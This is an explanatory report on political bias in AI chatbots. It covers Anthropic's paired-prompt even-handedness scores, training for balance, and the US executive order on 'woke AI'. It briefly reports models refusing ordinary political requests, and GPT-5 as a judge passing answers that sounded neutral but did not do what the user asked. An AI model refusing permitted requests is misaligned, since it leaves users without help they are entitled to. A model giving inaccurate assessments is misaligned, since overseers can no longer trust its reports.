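Anthropic tests a model with pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political views. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, analysis and jokes. One pair, for example, reflects Democratic and Republican views on healthcare. Anthropic uses a Claude model to check whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

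These were the scores for even-handedness in November 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not fully equal because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts (standing instructions), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's system prompt asks for even-handedness, and Anthropic notes that such prompts can make a substantial difference.

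The choice of judge also matters. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements, compared with 85% among human raters in a similar test. But two models can agree because they share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

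Anthropic trains its models to be politically balanced using reinforcement learning that rewards answers close to a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others include discussing different views objectively and respecting both traditional and progressive values.

Anthropic's latest results suggest that the training can work without a system prompt. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without one, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.

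A score this high leaves little room to detect further progress, and it measures only one of the three targets. Claude can help both sides equally well on request and still offer left-leaning arguments unprompted when a user asks a plain question, as Opus 4.8 did in 43% of its answers to Schaul. Neither company has published an experiment that isolates the effect of its political training by comparing otherwise identical models.

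### Why do companies' models differ?

Ceron and colleagues found closely matching political stances in the web corpora they audited, yet Gemini and GPT-5.5 gave very different answers to the same questions. The difference most likely comes from the companies' later choices in fine-tuning and in the instructions they give their models. The Stanford and Dartmouth study supports this, since an instruction to be neutral alone changed how slanted the answers seemed. But the companies keep their corpora secret, so outsiders can't rule out differences in the data.

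Describing a model as conservative is not enough to change its political lean. Gab says it built Arya with "conservative principles", yet it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in Schaul's test. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output.

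Grok also took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights that matches Elon Musk's public views. The Decoder sees this as a sign that someone intervened on particular topics. If so, a developer can change a model's answers on one subject without changing its general lean. This would help explain why Grok looks left-leaning in one test and right-leaning in another, depending on the questions.

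### What the US government requires of its suppliers

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

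The order applies only to what the government buys. In October 2025, Axios (2025) reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* that it was still unclear how companies could comply. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into contracts, collect documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies from suppliers, and update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Agencies were still carrying out the order in October 2026, when the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders a memo on how to apply both principles, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

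The ban on partisan judgements concerns what a developer intended, so a model could give mostly left-leaning answers without breaking the rule if nobody meant it to. Because intentions are hard to prove, the rule faces one of the difficulties Fisher and colleagues describe. The order partly avoids this problem by letting suppliers comply by disclosing information such as system prompts and test results, which resembles Fisher and colleagues' proposal to publish a model's known biases.

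Critics object that the order lets the state decide what counts as neutral. It names DEI as a dogma but no conservative equivalent, so the order itself would do badly on a test of mirrored treatment. Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear AI would start tilting to the right. A defender can answer that DEI is only an example, that the rule covers partisan judgements of every kind, and that the government, like any customer, may specify what it wants to buy. Fisher and colleagues note that the First Amendment may protect companies from government limits on how they moderate speech, but a purchasing rule is easier to defend than a general ban.

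The defence is weaker if a company sells nearly the same model to everyone, because the government's preferences could then reach the public too. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's publication of its political test in the context of the administration's growing campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had been reporting such tests since February 2025, five months before the order, so the timing doesn't show that the campaign changed Claude.

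Disclosing a model's instructions and test results is easier to justify than setting an official definition of neutrality, because people can then judge the model against whichever standard they prefer. They can do this only if the documents are released to the public as well as to the agency that buys the model.
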